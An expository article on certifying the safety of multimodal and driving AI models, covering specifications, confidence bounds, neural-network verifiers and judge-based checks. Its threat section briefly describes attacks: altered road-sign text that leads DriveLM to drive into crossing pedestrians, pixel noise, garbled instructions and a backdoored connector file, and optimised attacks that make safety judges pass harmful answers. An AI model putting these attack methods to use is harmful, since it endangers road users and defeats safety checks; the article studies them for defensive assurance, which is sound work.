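# Certifiable Safety Guarantees for Multimodal AI Systems, and Whether Large Learned Models Can Have Them

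## What a safety certificate says

A safety certificate for an AI system is a checkable statement that the system meets a written requirement over stated inputs. The support for this statement can be a mathematical proof or a statistical argument from a sample of trials. If it is statistical, the certificate also gives a confidence level. Programs that produce such proofs for neural networks have competed every year since 2020, mostly on networks far smaller than a chatbot. Multimodal models are harder to certify. They take in images, text, sound or sensor readings together and answer in words or actions. The large ones have billions of parameters, and whether an answer is safe often depends on what is in an input image.

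### How the models work, and where bad inputs get in

Most vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, have three parts. An encoder $E$ turns the image $I$ into a list of feature vectors, $V = E(I)$. A connector $c$, often a one- or two-layer network, converts these into vectors of the size the language model takes as input, $Z_v = c(V)$. The language model then processes $Z_v$ and the vectors for the instruction's words, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) treats this pipeline as standard, and the open model *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) follows it.

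Some newer models have no encoder, so a guarantee about the encoder alone cannot apply to them. *From Pixels to Words* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single network that takes in the picture almost raw, with one token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels. The paper's smaller model scores 54.7 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, against 53.4 for Qwen3-VL, an encoder-based model of the same size class. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) places Gemma4-12B in the same encoder-free group.

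Vision-language-action models produce robot actions. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, a text command. It writes a short piece of reasoning about the scene, and a separate decoder then produces a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), that decoder uses the language model's internal state at every layer, so the path depends on more than the written reasoning, and a certificate for the reasoning text would not cover the path.

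A simplified version of such a system receives one image $x$ from a forward camera and one text instruction $t$, such as "continue to the station". Its output $f(x,t)$ is either stop or go.

A bad input can reach this model by several routes. The image is the best-studied route. Of the 65 works tabulated in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), 58 involve pictures or video. Many of these attacks add faint noise to the pixels, a weakness that encoders inherit from earlier image classifiers. An attacker can also put writing in the scene. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed the driving model DriveLM a street with pedestrians crossing and a sign that read "Proceed". The model correctly stopped, but it drove on when they changed the sign's colours and kept the word. When they tuned the wording, colour and placement, the attack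 succeeded in 81.8 percent of simulated DriveLM cases.

Telling the model to ignore all writing would not help, because drivers need signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports a test in which a model instructed to "drive forward" ignored a "Road Closed" sign and chose to drive. This failure required no attacker. Attackers can also exploit the instruction. *ReasonBreak* (2026) found that plainly worded malicious instructions barely moved the planned path of Alpamayo 1.5, while garbled text did more harm. They can also tamper with the system before anyone switches it on. Developers sometimes download a connector separately from the encoder and the language model, and the attack in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) targets that small file.

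### The parts of a certificate

A certificate must state the system it covers, the specification, the inputs, the strength of the claim, the assumptions and, if it rests on sampling, the confidence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) instead divides the problem into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that connects them. The world model is a mathematical description of how the surroundings behave, and it covers the inputs and many of the assumptions.

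A certificate must define the system carefully, because "the model" can mean a file of weights, those weights plus the software that resizes images and picks tokens, or the whole car. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that, for some questions, the network outputs recorded by competing tools differed from those the reference software computed for the same inputs. More fundamentally, Daggitt (2026) notes in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the file format for these networks has no fixed formal meaning. A proof about the file therefore leaves some doubt about which running program it covers. The gap between the network and the car is even larger. An open-loop proof covers the network's output for given inputs, whereas a closed-loop proof covers what happens over time as that output moves a vehicle and the movement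 changes the next input.

For the stop-or-go model, a specification might be "answer stop whenever a person is in the lane within 30 metres". Turning "person" and "lane" into conditions on pixels is itself a hard problem. For free text, a judge (a rule or a second model that labels outputs) usually stands in for the specification, and the guarantee then holds relative to that judge. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) say this explicitly about their own method in *BEAVER*. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) makes the more general point that a proof shows that the system satisfies the encoded condition, and that whether the condition captures safety or the law is a matter for governance.

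The claim can cover every input in a set or an average over a distribution of inputs. The strength of the claim is a separate choice, and people often confuse it with confidence. Wadhwa and colleagues compute lower and upper limits on the probability that a model's response to one prompt passes the judge. These limits hold with certainty, even though they bound a probability. A confidence level of 95 percent applies only when they sample prompts from a distribution to make a claim about the whole distribution.

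*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that yes-or-no guarantees are ill-defined for whole systems built on language models, since the models pick their words partly at random. This claim is too strong for stop-or-go, because a designer can make the model always return the more likely answer. The paper also argues, more convincingly, that sensor noise and changing conditions weaken any yes-or-no claim once the system leaves the formal model and operates on a road. In those cases, the assumptions behind the claim have failed. A certificate for stop-or-go would have to assume at least that the weights in the car are the verified ones and that dirt does not cover the lens.

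### Measuring a change, settling a question, counting failures

Many certificates promise that small changes to an input will not alter the answer, so they need a measure of "small". An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the list of changes to those numbers. Three measures are common:

- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.
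- $\ell_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $\ell_0$ is the number of entries that changed at all, by however much. (Some authors count pixels instead of entries, and for text the count is of tokens.)

A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million entries. Brightening each entry by 1/255, which nobody would notice, gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.004, an $\ell_2$ distance of about 6.8 and an $\ell_0$ distance of three million. For a sticker that covers one percent of the picture and turns black to white, the same three distances are 1, about 173 and 30,000. A guarantee for $\ell_\infty$ changes up to 0.004 therefore covers the brightening but not the sticker, while a guarantee for $\ell_0$ changes up to 30,000 covers the sticker but not the brightening. None of these distances measures how much the meaning of an image changes. The "Proceed"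 sign is a large change in $\ell_\infty$ even when it fills only a corner of the frame.

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to establish whether the property holds. It is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. Only soundness is essential to a certificate, and the competition's scoring reflects this by awarding 10 points for a correct result and none for "unknown", and deducting 150 for a wrong result. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that the computation complete verifiers need grows exponentially in the worst case, and that incomplete verifiers avoid this by using a looser approximation of the network. Suppose the property is that stop scores higher than go on every image in some set, and the true margin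 is always at least 0.1. A loose approximation may show only that the margin stays above −0.2, in which case the verifier returns "unknown" even though the property is true.

Where proof is out of reach, one can count. Run the system on $n$ independent cases drawn from one distribution and record $k$ failures. The Clopper-Pearson interval is a confidence interval for the unknown failure rate $p$, computed from $n$ and $k$ alone. Its one-sided upper limit $U$ at confidence $1-\gamma$ is the value of $p$ at which a result as good as the observed one, $k$ failures or fewer, would have probability exactly $\gamma$. (The two-sided version splits $\gamma$ between an upper and a lower limit.) With no failures the equation is short:

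$$(1-U)^n = \gamma, \qquad U = 1-\gamma^{1/n}.$$

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that it takes 2,995 trials without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. One failure in those trials raises the limit to about 0.16 percent.

The 95 percent means that over many repeated audits, at least 95 percent of the limits would lie above the true failure rate. It is not the probability that this particular system is safe. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows why the more familiar error bars, which assume a bell curve, are useless when there are zero failures. Their width shrinks to zero, as if the rate were known exactly. The paper also finds Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary and recommends other intervals for reporting benchmark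 scores. For a certificate, the extra width is acceptable because the coverage never drops below the stated level. That guarantee fails if the trials depend on one another, as when a thousand test images come from ten drives, or if the testers stop as soon as the count looks good.

### Five guarantees for one model

Here, an answer is unsafe if the model outputs "go" while a person is standing in the lane. "Certified safe" could mean any of five quite different statements about the stop-or-go model.

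1. Every image in a set. For every image that a given simulator can render of a person 5 to 30 metres ahead in daylight, the model answers stop.
2. Every small change to one image. For one photograph $x_0$ and every $\delta$ within a stated distance, $f(x_0+\delta, t) = f(x_0, t)$.
3. A rate over a distribution. With 95 percent confidence, the model gives an unsafe answer in at most one in a thousand of the scenes that a delivery van meets in a certain city.
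4. Calibrated abstention. The model may decline and hand over to a human. Engineers set the threshold for declining on held-out scenes, so that on new, similar scenes the probability of an unsafe answer without a handover is at most one percent.
5. The vehicle, whatever the model says. A separate controller with its own range sensor brakes in time for any person in the lane, under stated limits on tyre grip, sensor error and how fast people move.

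Four hypothetical systems show how these guarantees differ. In these examples, a person stands in the lane in 5 percent of the city's scenes, none of the systems ever declines, and the small-change guarantee uses an $\ell_0$ limit large enough to allow a sticker.

| System | Set | Small change | Rate | Abstention | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers go; separate brake works | no | yes | no | no | yes |
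| Always answers stop; no separate brake | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Right on every scene unless a certain sticker, found nowhere in the city or the simulator, is in view; no separate brake | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Right on simulator images, go on every photograph; no separate brake | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Every column has a "yes" in some row where another column has a "no", so none of the five guarantees implies all the others. The model that always answers "go" is perfectly robust because no change to any image changes its decision. A robustness guarantee applies to whatever answer the model already gives, even if that answer is wrong. The model that always answers "stop" meets the first four guarantees without ever driving anywhere, because the specification doesn't require the car to make progress. Even with this model, the car can still skid on ice and hit someone.

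One guarantee can imply another in special cases. The first implies the second if its set contains every small change to $x_0$. If engineers tighten the abstention limit to one in a thousand, they bound the rate of unsafe answers the van acts on, though the model's answers before abstention may be unsafe far more often. Even within a limit of one in a thousand, a van that meets 2,000 scenes a day can fail twice a day on average.

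### Certificates, benchmark scores and official approval

A benchmark score is a count of successes on a fixed list of test cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how near to a certificate such a score can come. No harmful answers to the 520 requests of AdvBench, a widely used list, gives a Clopper-Pearson limit of 0.57 percent, provided the requests behave like independent draws. But the limit applies to the distribution behind the test. If the failures sit in a region that the test almost never samples and real use often does, a clean score puts no ceiling at all on the failure rate in use. Some assumption has to link the two, and Kaur's measurements suggest that it is a substantial one: benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled real users' queries. (Kaur compared them with ordinary traffic only; real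 attackers' requests may lie closer.)

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) write in *Controllable AI* that a benchmark measures typical behaviour and developers can overfit to it, while a certificate holds for any distribution of prompts and comes with stated conditions under which it can fail. They are right about the stated conditions. Their claim about distributions is true of proofs over a set but false of most statistical certificates, including one of their own, which covers a chosen fraction of starting prompts drawn from a specified distribution. A certificate adds to a score a written statement of the distribution, the independence assumption and the error bound, so that others can challenge them.

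A regulator's approval, unlike a proof, is a decision by an accountable body that a product may operate under written conditions. Officials can weigh test drives, design records and plans for handling incidents, and they may approve a system without any proof about it. A proof of the small-change guarantee for one photograph would give them little reason to allow a car on the road. Amo Alonso and Pavone would like certificates to be required before deployment, which they present as a future step. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) described formal verification as a 100 percent guarantee given specified assumptions, and concluded that the methods of the time could not yet support strong assurances about how the most capable systems would behave.

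## Writing a safety requirement for images and language

Before anyone can prove or measure a model's safety, someone has to define safety in a form that a computer can check. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system $S$, a model of its environment $E$, and the property $\Phi$ to verify. The verifier returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample when the answer is no. Engineers can write all three inputs for a circuit, but they cannot write $\Phi$ for a network that has to tell people from other objects, because no known formula over pixel values picks out exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. A hand-programmed detector would need the same missing formula. Harm in language is no easier to specify, since the same sentence can be harmless as a reply to one request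 and dangerous as a reply to another. Seshia and colleagues consider such specifications "hard, perhaps even impossible" when the task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

Their remedy is to specify the whole system instead of the learned part. For example, the requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object can be stated in metres, without reference to pixels. This helps, but the network still receives pixels, so a proof needs an environment model $E$ that includes every image the camera could deliver when a person stands 12 metres ahead. The proof therefore still needs the missing definition of a pedestrian, now in $E$ instead of $\Phi$. Engineers cannot simply let $E$ include everything, because Seshia and colleagues warn that an overly permissive model produces so many spurious bug reports that verification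 becomes useless. The remedy hardly applies to a chatbot, because the answer is the behaviour of the whole system and has no physical quantity like distance to specify.

Researchers therefore replace the missing formula with something they can compute. They use five such substitutes, each of which leaves out a different part of the original requirement.

### Small changes to pixels

Most work on verifying image networks aims to prove the small-change guarantee around a single photograph, which is a precise requirement. In one benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, no colour value may change by more than 1/255. Another, for a network with 138 million parameters, includes changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

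Real hazards rarely involve such small pixel changes. A cloud that dims a scene by a fifth changes a white pixel by 51/255. Enlarging the perturbation set to allow changes of that size does not help, because the set would then also contain images in which a person in grey clothes, whose pixels differ from the road's by less than a fifth of the full range, disappears against the road. A good model should not give the same answer for all of those images. The problem is worse for text, because inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction.

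### A generator in place of the camera

For one narrow task, steering a small aircraft along a runway by camera, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, managed to state the requirement in physical terms. They point out that robustness to noise misses such things as lighting and skid marks. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state $s$: its distance $p$ from the centre line and its heading error $\theta$. The team trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to draw images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. The resulting generator $G$ takes $s$ and two latent variables $z$, which stand for whatever else differs between pictures from the same state, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view. It draws the 8-by-16 greyscale image that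 the controller $f$ would receive. Joined together, the two networks form a single network $f(G(s,z))$ with four inputs instead of 128, and the requirement becomes

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0,\ \forall z_0, z_1, \ldots \in Z: \quad |p_t| \le 10 \text{ metres at every step } t,$$

where $S_0$ is the set of starting states and $Z$ the allowed range of the latent variables.

To check it, Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network could produce. They used these angles and the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft might enter next, and then to identify the cells from which it would always stay on the runway. The guarantee held for any starting position on the runway if the heading error was reasonably small. If the initial heading error was below 10 degrees, the aircraft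 also settled near the centre within 16 seconds.

The proof covers only the images that $G$ can generate. The training pictures came from a single 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for later work. When the generator produced strange images near the edges of its latent range, they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. That removed the bad images from the guarantee, but a narrower range can also remove good ones, so they checked how far each training picture lay from the nearest image the generator could produce. The check is sensible, but it compares the generator with the simulator, not with a real runway. One could strengthen the result by proving the property for every image within some distance $r$ of a generated one. The proof would then cover any real image that close, but someone would still have to estimate $r$ from a sample.

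The task was also very small. Each image in the verified version had 128 numbers, while the original colour camera images had 216,000 (200 by 360 pixels, with three colour values per pixel), according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024).

Another weakness is that a GAN's latent variables have no definite physical meaning, so nobody can tell which conditions a proof over a range of them covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead uses an image generator trained with physical quantities, such as lighting, as its latent variables. Akinwande and colleagues applied it to a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, dividing the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. On an older greyscale version of the problem that used a GAN, their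 verifier settled every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in the other 3,464. The method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* had left 38 percent undecided. With the new generator and colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, they settled more than 80 percent of the cells, and nearly all of the rest had not yet been analysed. For the colour result, they replaced the benchmark's perception network with one that is easier to verify.

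The new generator reproduced unseen frames more faithfully than the GANs did, but those frames also came from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates the generator to the camera. Extending the approach to the stop-or-go model would require variables for clothing, posture, umbrellas, wheelchairs and so on, and completing that list looks about as hard as writing the formula for a pedestrian.

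### Captions as directions of change

One can name each kind of change in words instead of training a generator for it. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP, a pair of encoders that map images and captions to unit vectors in a shared space but do not write text. CLIP classifies an image with vector $z$ by picking the class $c$ whose caption vector $u_c$ gives the largest inner product $\langle z, u_c\rangle$.

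Suppose the image shows gyoza and the question is whether a more triangular shape would change the label. Two captions, "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", give two vectors, and these span a plane. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors in that plane. The method splits $z$ into a part inside the plane, of length $r$, and a remainder $z_\perp$. It then rotates the first part towards the second caption and leaves the remainder alone:

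$$\gamma(\varphi) = r(\cos\varphi\, e_1 + \sin\varphi\, e_2) + z_\perp.$$

The angle $\varphi$ measures how far the change has gone. Along this arc, the lead of class $c$ over class $c'$ is

$$\langle \gamma(\varphi), u_c - u_{c'}\rangle = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C,$$

with constants $A$, $B$ and $C$ that follow from the vectors. The label can change only at an angle where one of these expressions is zero, so solving for the zeros gives the exact intervals on which the label is constant. In the gyoza example the label holds for the first 77 percent of the range and then becomes "samosa".

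The calculation is exact for the arc, but photographs of increasingly triangular gyoza may not follow the arc. Yang and colleagues tested this with sequences of real and generated pictures. They fitted a path to each sequence and compared the share of the path on which the label held with the corresponding share of the arc. For colour changes in photographs of cars, the average gap was 11.3 percentage points, against 32.8 for ExactLine, an earlier method that blends two images in a straight line. The caption method had a smaller gap than ExactLine in most of the tests, but for the backgrounds of aircraft photographs its gap was 14.9 points and ExactLine's was 13.0. For changes of viewpoint on aircraft its gap was 26.8 points, which is a large error for a certificate. The tests on real photographs are also less independent than they look, because CLIP itself put the pictures in order.

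Yang and colleagues offer a way to allow for the mismatch. If matching images and captons always lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other, the mismatch cannot change a label whose lead over every rival exceeds $\delta\,\lVert u_c - u_{c'}\rVert$. But the lead can never exceed $\lVert u_c - u_{c'}\rVert$, since all the image vectors have length one. The method can therefore certify nothing if $\delta$ is 1 or more, as it must be if any matching pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or less. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues chose $\delta$ by hand rather than measuring it. They warn against reading their results as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or for safety-critical use. The results are better suited to finding which described changes are likely to confuse a model.

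### Harmful regions inside a classifier

Language has no simulator or equations of motion, so in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for a definition of harm inside the model. They studied guardrail classifiers, which score text for harm, and trained three from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each, the main network turns a text into a vector $x$, and a final layer computes the score $\sigma(w\cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold $\tau$.

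Their first method draws a box around the vectors of 10,000 texts known to be toxic, after rotating the axes to make the box fit tightly. If coordinate $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the lowest value the final layer can produce before applying $\sigma$ is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b.$$

If $\sigma(z_{\min}) > \tau$, the classifier flags every vector in the box. The worst case is always at a corner, so no search is necessary. Kezins and colleagues also tried several smaller boxes around clusters of vectors. Every configuration failed for all three classifiers.

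The second method replaces the box with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same vectors, and computes how much of the mixture lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, that share was 55 percent for BERT, 90 percent for GPT-2 and 80 percent for Llama. When the thresholds were lowered to catch all 100 toxic texts in a test set, BERT rose to 100 percent and GPT-2 to 98. Llama's threshold already caught all 100, so its share stayed at 80 percent. The precision figures in the paper imply that at these lower thresholds BERT also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts and GPT-2 flagged 83.

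These results may not apply to text that someone could type. Texts produce isolated points in the vector space, and most of a box may be vectors that no text produces. Kezins and colleagues cannot turn a failing corner back into a prompt. They reply that the failures are real, since some of the toxic texts they used to build the boxes already scored between 0.002 and 0.070. Those failures are real, but ordinary testing finds them too. The single box around all 10,000 texts contains the missed ones, so it was bound to fail before anyone computed its worst corner. Boxes built only from texts that the classifier catches would have made a more informative test.

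If a box passed, the empty space in it would do no harm, because the guarantee would hold for every vector inside, including those that texts can reach. But harmful texts can still land outside it. In a test on new toxic texts, the single box for Llama captured only 23 percent. The proof also covers only the final layer, so it places no limit on where the main network sends a reworded attack. The mixture percentages have a related weakness, because they describe the fitted clouds rather than the prompts that people write. For example, the Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic test texts at the threshold where its mixture figure was 80 percent.

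### A judge as the specification

A scene graph, which lists the objects in a picture and their relations, can make part of a requirement explicit, but for free-form answers the usual substitute is a judge. A fixed judge is as precise as any formula, but the certificate limits only how often the judge flags an answer as unsafe, and turning this into a limit on harm takes one more step. Let $q$ be the true rate of unsafe answers and $m$ the share of unsafe answers that the judge misses. The judge flags at least $(1-m)q$ of all answers, so if a certificate shows that it flags at most $U$, then

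$$q \le \frac{U}{1-m}.$$

With $U$ at 0.1 percent and a judge that misses half of the unsafe answers, the true rate may be as high as 0.2 percent. If the judge misses every unsafe answer, there is no limit on the true rate. False alarms are less serious, since they only make the system look less safe than it is. The same errors affect any certified radius that relies on a judge's labels.

Measured values of $m$ vary widely. *SARSteer* (2025) compared its judge with human labels on 500 answers from models that accept audio. The judge passed 3 of the 186 answers that humans called unsafe (1.6 percent) and flagged 43 of the 314 that they called safe. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-negative rate of 9.6 percent on 270 answers, but that is a share of all the answers. The paper's other numbers imply that the judge missed about 13 percent of the unsafe ones.

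Deliberate attacks make judges much less reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four published judges with 6,642 human labels on answers that several attack methods had drawn from language models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This overstates the problem for ordinary use, because humans labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded easy refusals. But a certificate against attackers needs a value of $m$ that holds under attack. The paper also describes experiments by Li and colleagues (2025) in which optimised attacks led judges to pass every harmful answer.

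Images make safety harder to judge. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) used questions that are harmful only in combination with an image, such as "Should I jump in front of this?" with a photograph of a train. GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Flash, tested as judges, agreed better with humans when they had a reference answer, but their ability to detect unsafe answers remained limited. Newer models may do better, but even a model that imitated human raters perfectly would inherit their disagreements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, two raters reached 0.81 on text-only answers and 0.68 on answers to questions with images.

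Some of the disagreement is about the standard. The test suite that Noe and colleagues extended counts every refusal as safe, but their own raters marked some refusals as violations because the answers did nothing to discourage a harmful act. A model that always refused in this way could be certified under the test suite's standard and fail under the raters' standard.

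## Proving properties of the network itself

A trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. If a requirement comes down to inequalities on the numbers that enter and leave it, one can try to prove the requirement from the weights alone, with no test data. Write $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of inputs and $\psi$ for the requirement on the output. The question is whether

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \quad \psi(f(x)).$$

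A verifier usually searches for a counterexample, an input in $\mathcal{X}$ whose output violates $\psi$, and proves the property by showing that none exists. For the small-change guarantee on the stop-or-go model, $\mathcal{X}$ contains every image within a given $\ell_\infty$ distance of one photograph, and $\psi$ requires stop to score higher than go. Testing the images one at a time is infeasible, because even two settings for each of three million colour values give $2^{3{,}000{,}000}$ images. Verifiers therefore send the whole set through the network in one calculation, which may overestimate the range of outputs but must never underestimate it.

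### Intervals, lines and cases

Interval bound propagation replaces each number with a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. For a layer that computes $y = Wx + b$, the new limits are

$$l_y = W^+ l_x + W^- u_x + b, \qquad u_y = W^+ u_x + W^- l_x + b,$$

where $W^+$ keeps the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. This takes little more work than running the network, but the limits soon become too wide to be useful.

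*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* shows why with a small example. Two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each range over [−1, 1]. One layer computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, which both range over [−2, 2]. The next layer computes $z = y_1 + y_2$, and interval arithmetic puts $z$ in [−4, 4]. But $z$ equals $2x_1$, so its true range is [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ as independent, so it allows both to equal 2 at once, even though that would require $x_2$ to be both 1 and −1. In a deep network, the excess multiplies from layer to layer.

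CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps formulas instead of limits. It starts at the output and works back until it has bounded the output by linear functions of the original inputs. In the example it arrives at $2x_1$ and so at the exact range. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, of which the simplest is the ReLU. It returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. When a ReLU's input $y$ can lie anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, CROWN encloses the function between two straight lines:

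$$\lambda y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Suppose the example has a ReLU after each $y$, so that $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$, and the task is to prove that $z$ stays below 2.5. The true range is [0, 2], and intervals give [0, 4]. CROWN's upper line for each ReLU is $y/2 + 1$, which gives $z \le (y_1+y_2)/2 + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3$. This bound is tighter than 4 but still above 2.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

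The lower line gives a valid bound for any slope $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. With $\lambda = 1$ for both neurons, CROWN finds only $z \ge -2$, whereas $\lambda = 0$ gives $z \ge 0$, the true minimum. α-CROWN, a refinement, searches for a good slope for each neuron, using the kind of gradient method that trains networks. The bounds stay valid even if the search finds poor slopes, though they are looser. The search cannot improve the upper limit of 3 in this example, because the slope of the upper line is fixed.

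Branch and bound divides the problem into cases. If $y_1 < 0$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1) = 0$ and $z \le y_2/2 + 1 \le 2$. If $y_1 \ge 0$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1) = y_1$, but the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits this case again on the sign of $y_2$. If $y_2 \ge 0$, then $z = 2x_1 \le 2$, and if $y_2 < 0$, then $z = x_1 + x_2 \le 2$. In all three final cases $z$ is below 2.5, which proves the property. Splitting every neuron of a ReLU network leaves only linear pieces, so the method is complete, but $n$ undecided neurons can produce $2^n$ cases.

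Much recent progress has come from handling these cases faster. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, builds the splits into the bound calculation, so a graphics processor (GPU) can work on thousands of cases at once. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) also uses each split to cut away parts of the input set that the case rules out. On some problems this removed 96 percent of the cases. The paper's GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds per round to tighten the bounds about as well as a general-purpose solver did in 2.47 seconds.

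### What NP-completeness means in practice

The paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier, proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has a form like "A is true or B is false or C is true". It converts any such list into a ReLU network and a property that fails exactly when the conditions can all be satisfied. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no program can do this.

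The theorem is about the worst case, and a particular network may be easy. The 2026 competition even included 100 logic puzzles in network form, with up to 100 variables each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four of the 13 tools solved all of them in the time allowed. Nor does the theorem limit incomplete methods such as CROWN, on which verifiers for large networks usually rely, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). (Since a ReLU network has finitely many cases, the question is at least decidable, unlike some broader questions about AI behaviour.)

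The theorem matters for certificates because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, while a proof that none exists may consist of millions of cases. There is no known way to make all such proofs short.

### What transformers add

Most language models and many image encoders are transformers, which process a list of token vectors and let each token draw information from the others through attention. For each token the network computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. A token with query $q$ then receives

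$$o = \sum_j s_j v_j, \qquad s_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_i e^{a_i}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The formula for $s_j$, known as softmax, turns the scores $a_j$ into positive weights that add up to 1.

When the input varies, the score multiplies two varying quantities, $q$ and $k_j$. Suppose $q = 1 + x$ and $k = 1 - x$, with $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5. Each lies in [0.5, 1.5], so interval arithmetic bounds the product within [0.25, 2.25]. The true product is $1 - x^2$, which stays within [0.75, 1], a range one-eighth as wide. Straight-line bounds help less here than with a ReLU, because splitting the input range never makes a product exactly linear. The weighted sum then multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain values, which loosens the bounds again.

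Bounding each softmax weight separately loses information in another way. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights that lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. These intervals allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5, so a verifier that uses only the intervals cannot prove that the first weight is always the largest. But the weights must add up to 1, and the three lower limits already do, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first weight therefore always exceeds the second by 0.2.

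Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, compute a sound bound and prove that it is the tightest that score intervals alone allow. The computation required grows only slightly faster than the number of tokens. A tighter bound would have to use relationships between different scores, or between scores and values, which the intervals don't capture.

Transformers also normalise each token's vector, usually by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both of which depend on the input. Zhang and colleagues show that each normalised coordinate lies within $\pm\sqrt{d-1}$, where $d$ is now the number of entries in the token's vector. This limit stops the bounds from growing indefinitely, but for a vector of 768 numbers it is about ±27.7, which is far too wide to prove much by itself.

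Long inputs can shrink the certified radius in some architectures. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes tests on small recurrent language models, which read one word at a time and update an internal memory. The tests altered one word's vector and tracked the certified radius as that word moved up to 1,024 tokens back. With plain intervals, the radius collapsed for two older designs, GRU and LSTM, but not for Mamba. This newer design updates each memory coordinate through a nonnegative multiplier, which probably leaves little cancellation that interval bounds would fail to capture.

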